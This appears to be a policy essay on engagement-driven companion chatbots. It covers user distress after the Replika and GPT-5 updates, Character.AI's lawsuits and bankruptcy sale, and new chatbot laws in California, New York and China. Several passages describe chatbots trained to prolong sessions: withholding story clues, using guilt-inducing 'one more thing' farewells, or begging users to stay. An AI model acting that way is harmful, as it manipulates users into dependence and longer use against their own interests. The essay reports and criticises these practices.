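In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and his colleagues measured the reaction to two such changes. They classified 54,861 posts made on Reddit's Replika and ChatGPT forums in the 30 days before and after each update. The Replika update of February 2023 abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers in other countries. The ChatGPT update was the announced switch to GPT-5.

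| | Negative posts before the update | Negative posts after the update | Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Boles reports that users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". These figures are good evidence that the updates upset people on the forums, but they don't measure how many users were upset. People angry about an update had more reason to post, and some of the ChatGPT complaints may have been about worse answers rather than a lost relationship. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users aren't typical and that a post mentioning depression isn't a diagnosis.

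The grief also doesn't show whether the earlier chatbot was good or bad for people. De Freitas thinks that attachment to a chatbot can bring benefits, including a sense of security, but that it leaves the user vulnerable to whatever the company does next. A correction can therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect. A company that never encouraged attachment doesn't face this problem.

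Correcting engagement-driven training would probably lose a general assistant less business than it would a companion app. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, but losing them all would barely change the total. At a companion company, attached users may be most of the paying customers. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

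Those customers can also leave for a competitor. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who, after an update, tried to preserve a companion by giving it new instructions or recreating it on another platform. If a competitor offers the old behaviour, the company that corrects its chatbot loses revenue and the users may be no safer. A rule covering every company would reduce this problem.

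An A/B test on existing users can exaggerate how many users a company would lose by making its chatbot less clingy, because many will compare the new version with the one they have lost. New users aren't attached to the old version, so their retention is a better guide to how the new one would do in the long run. Chai already tested its models on new users, although it was trying to raise engagement.

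How a company makes the change probably matters too. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships, and proposes that companions help people build skills for human relationships before the relationship with the companion ends. A company could also give notice, as OpenAI did before GPT-5, and let people save their conversations. Users still protested OpenAI's change, but negative posts rose less than after Replika's sudden one. The two products differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the notice.

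### When enjoying the time is the point

In fiction and games, enjoyable time is the benefit. If someone spends four hours solving a murder with a chatbot detective and is still glad of it the next day, she got the benefit she wanted. Readers don't usually fault a novel for keeping them up late. A company that rewards long sessions may be rewarding better stories, and penalizing length would make its product worse.

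Heavy use of a role-play app isn't necessarily harmful, but optimising for length still isn't safe, because a story can get longer without getting better.

Suppose the murder takes three hours to solve, and the player values each hour at 3, compared with 1 for an hour spent on something else. Her net benefit is 3 × (3 − 1) = 6. The company then trains the characters for longer sessions, and they learn to hold back clues until the story takes five hours. If she values the two extra hours at only 0.5 each, they change her benefit by 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, leaving a total of 5. The longer game benefits her less, although she may still say that she enjoyed it.

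A chatbot that pressured the player instead of her character would also count as drifting. A jealous lover can beg the hero to stay as part of the plot, but shouldn't beg the player to stay when she types that she has to get up for work. In De Freitas's experiments, the "one more thing" farewell kept people talking without increasing their enjoyment, so it failed even as entertainment.

Charging users can also distort a story. Character.AI introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. If an app sold individual messages, training for revenue could favour characters who always break off just before a confession. Good serials also make readers wait, and readers often enjoy it, so the practice should be judged by whether players later think the story was worth what they spent.

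A company could check whether longer sessions benefit players by asking a sample of them the next day whether they would spend the same time and money again. If sessions grow longer and the answers stay the same or improve, the extra time is probably a benefit. If more players regret the longer sessions, the company has evidence that engagement is diverging from user benefit, and it doesn't have to decide how many hours of fiction are good for anyone.

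A product is harder to treat as pure entertainment when people also use it for companionship. In bankruptcy court, Character.AI described itself as an "entertainment platform". The Kentucky Attorney General, who is suing the company, quotes its marketing as promising that characters are "good at pretending to be real". Both descriptions may be fair, since one person may be writing a comedy with a character that another relies on every night for comfort. California's companion law handles this by treating chatbots differently depending on what they can discuss. It exempts a video-game character that keeps to the game and can't talk about subjects such as mental health or self-harm.

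### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

The profit formula leaves out the cost of lawsuits. As another invented example, suppose a harmful conversation leads to a $5 million settlement. If this happens once a month for every million users, the expected monthly cost is $5 per user, which turns the $4 profit on the subscriber who sends 3,000 messages into a $1 loss. If it happens once a month for every ten million users, the expected cost is 50 cents per user, and a company earning $16 from its heaviest users has little financial reason to change.

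Families have sued Character.AI over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several of the suits in early 2026.

In October 2025 the company began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, and it eventually ended their access altogether. This was a large correction for a product popular with teenagers, but revenue still grew, peaking at $5.3 million in August 2026. New advertising and increased marketing may have hidden a loss, so the figures don't show how much revenue the restrictions cost the company.

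Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs together with possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Adams also wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

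Character.ai's accounts suggest that operating costs were a major cause of its bankruptcy. From January to August, computing and staff cost about $9.5 million a month, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The company would have lost at least $4 million a month even without legal bills. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, likewise reports from the filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

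But young companies can lose money for years if investors keep paying. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away, which may have done more damage than the legal bills. Monthly computing costs had also fallen, from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026. With more investment, the company might have survived long enough to break even, or it might just have lost more money. The bankruptcy therefore isn't good evidence that engagement-driven products fail, or that protecting teenagers ruins a company.

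On 2 December the company announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, for the app, its models and its brand. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The two bids total about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

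The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected, saying the company's data includes chats from over 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer, and that the buyer is committed to the company's safety standards. The buyer will also take over an app that costs more to run than it earns. Unless costs fall much further, the buyer will need more revenue from each user, and the pressure to raise it could work against the commitment to safety.

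### What the new laws reach

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot isn't one. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

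The company must remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Character.AI users average two hours a day, and someone who spent that long on an app in one sitting would never see the reminder. The law lets an injured user sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. This gives companies a reason to comply with the law's duties, but none of those duties concerns what a company trains its chatbot to maximise.

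According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the California law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have required regular outside audits. The final law contains neither requirement. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, though that alone doesn't explain why legislators dropped these parts.

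The wording about engagement would have been hard to apply, because a detective story that improves every week encourages increased use, and so does a chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving. A narrower rule could have banned specific tactics, such as pressuring someone who has said goodbye.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few users were in distress or that the company failed to notice them. The reports don't have to include rewards, retention targets or the well-being of users who never mentioned suicide.

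New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, has similar limits. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. During continuing conversations, they must also remind users, including adults, at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. The reminders may help someone who has lost track of what the chatbot is, but most people attached to a companion already know it is a machine.

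In September 2026, California added laws to protect children online. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that they include limits on chatbot sessions, and *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (Education Week, 2026) reports that they penalise companies for harm to children. In the profit formula, a session limit restricts how many messages a child can send, which reduces what a company can earn by prolonging the conversation. The limit doesn't change the training reward, and it applies equally to good stories and manipulative ones.

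China's approach comes closest to regulating the objective itself. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that prohibited companies from designing products with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave.

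A ban on aiming for user dependence has a weakness, because a company could keep every update that raised retention and still honestly say that dependence was never its aim. To enforce the ban well, a regulator would have to examine how the company rewards its models, how it chooses between versions, and what happens to users afterwards.

It is also not always clear which products these laws cover. California excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. That exclusion may not cover ChatGPT, since people also use it for companionship. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about general-purpose chatbots. A company may bring its assistant within the law by making it warmer and giving it a longer memory.

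The lawsuits against OpenAI by Florida and eight other states could reach further than these statutes because they challenge how the company designed and presented ChatGPT. A settlement could, for example, require OpenAI to limit the weight it gives user approval in training or to test for dependence before a release. The suits could also force it to hand over records of its training rewards and release decisions, which California's annual reports will not contain.
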